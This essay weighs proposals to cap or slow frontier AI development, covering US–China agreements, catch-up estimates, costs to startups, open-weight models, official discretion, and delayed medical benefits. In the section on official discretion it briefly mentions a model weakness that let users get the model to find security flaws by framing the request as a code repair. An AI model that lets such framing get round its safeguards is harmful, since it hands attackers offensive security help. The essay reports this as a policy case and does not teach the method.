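Only an international agreement could cap the leading developers in both the United States and China, and no such agreement exists. MIRI has drafted a treaty. In September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which lets them warn each other but does not limit what either may build.

Amodei suggests four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and considers barely possible. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It considers a better guide to be the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but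 allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A first international cap would also have to limit something inspectors can check, such as the size of training runs in declared data centres.

Countries also have to want the agreement. The same article describes a model, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two countries race to build powerful AI. Their choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how much both would lose if someone lost control, and whether the prize exists. Sometimes the leader prefers to pause while the country behind speeds up to overtake it. In the model, this situation ends when the country behind becomes more worried about a catastrophe, and having fewer chips doesn't end it. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China may do more to make a cap possible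 than tighter export controls, although the controls could still lengthen the American lead.

Amodei's essay did not persuade Beijing to cooperate. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

Lifland and colleagues think the two countries could gain years or even decades by agreeing, compared with about a year from American action alone. But the countries would find it harder to agree on auditors, and a collapse of the agreement could be dangerous because unused chips would have built up in the meantime.

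### If China catches up

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that an American cap would not apply to Chinese companies, which could take the lead and then ignore whatever safety rules the United States had developed. The White House shares this worry.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States in raw capability. They think it would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies now rely heavily on American models and methods. If the lead is six months and both countries have been moving at the same pace, catching up in a year means China would advance at about half that pace without new American work to copy. A cap that halved American progress would then leave the gap unchanged. If Chinese companies could keep up their present pace under the cap, the gap would close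 in a year.

These estimates come from one group, and small differences in them matter. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. At either end of these ranges, the United States would probably keep its lead through a hold of a few weeks but would probably lose it during a hold of two years.

Moving quickly may not protect the American lead either. American companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so China might obtain a powerful new model soon after an American company trained it. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States could end up further ahead if it scaled more slowly while rapidly improving security. They would also let the United States speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That option makes a domestic cap safer to try, but the cap might then be lifted just as the most dangerous models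 arrived.

### If incumbents gain

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that strict rules would crush new companies that cannot afford to comply and strengthen Anthropic and its established competitors. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise describes OpenAI's proposed evaluations as a tollbooth that a startup would meet when it reached the frontier.

Evaluation could cost little compared with training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million if it used chips that perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second and cost $2 an hour. If evaluators cost $500,000 a year each, the 24 person-months of Apollo's assessment at OpenAI would cost $1 million, less than 1% of that. But The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which averages $200 million a year, more than the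 run would cost. A government could protect newcomers by defining the evaluation work narrowly and charging developers in proportion to the compute they use.

The form of the cap may matter more to smaller companies than the paperwork it requires. If every company may train models up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, smaller companies can catch up while the leader waits for its evaluations. If each company may use only four times the compute of its own largest model, a newcomer at 10^25 FLOP would have to stop for evaluation at 4 × 10^25 and again at 1.6 × 10^26 before reaching 4 × 10^26, even though other companies had already tested models of those sizes. A common limit is fairer to newcomers, and it restricts the larger models that nobody has tested. It still leaves some risk, because a newcomer's methods or safeguards might be worse.

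### If open-weight models escape

Critics of pacing worry that it would hurt companies that publish their models' weights. Another concern is that these models would escape the cap. A limit on training applies whether or not the developer intends to publish, but nobody can recall published weights if a later evaluation finds a danger. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted participating companies not to publish the weights of frontier models. They stressed that most models are not at the frontier and that publishing the weights of these other models is often valuable.

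A company outside the country could still publish a model above the domestic cap. If Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a year is about right, an American halt might delay a foreign open-weight model of the same capability by only months. That delay could still help if companies used it to repair software that the model could attack, but it would help much less against a danger with no defence ready.

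### If officials misuse their discretion

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models supports his concern. The government said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed a weakness that let users get the model to find security flaws by asking it to repair code. thezvi argues that Anthropic could not meet this condition, because a model good at writing secure code must also be able to recognise insecure code. Anthropic did release a later version, Fable 5.2, in November.

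Amodei's June proposal would restrict the government to four named risks and protect companies from favouritism. A cap could go further if the same compute limit applied to every developer and the release condition were published in advance. An official could still delay an evaluation for political reasons, so a company would need a quick appeal to a court or an independent panel. But safeguards can make the government powerless, and Calvin also objects that the leaked Anthropic bill seems to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model.

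### If useful services arrive later

People with diseases that better AI could help cure may lose the most from a delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still favours slower progress because he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

Delaying new models by a year could delay new medicines by less than that. Under a cap on training, researchers can keep using existing models. Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years passing through American or European regulators, and he thinks AI could replace some of the slow experiments involved. Faster approval could make up for part of the delay, but it wouldn't help people waiting for better software or cheaper legal advice.
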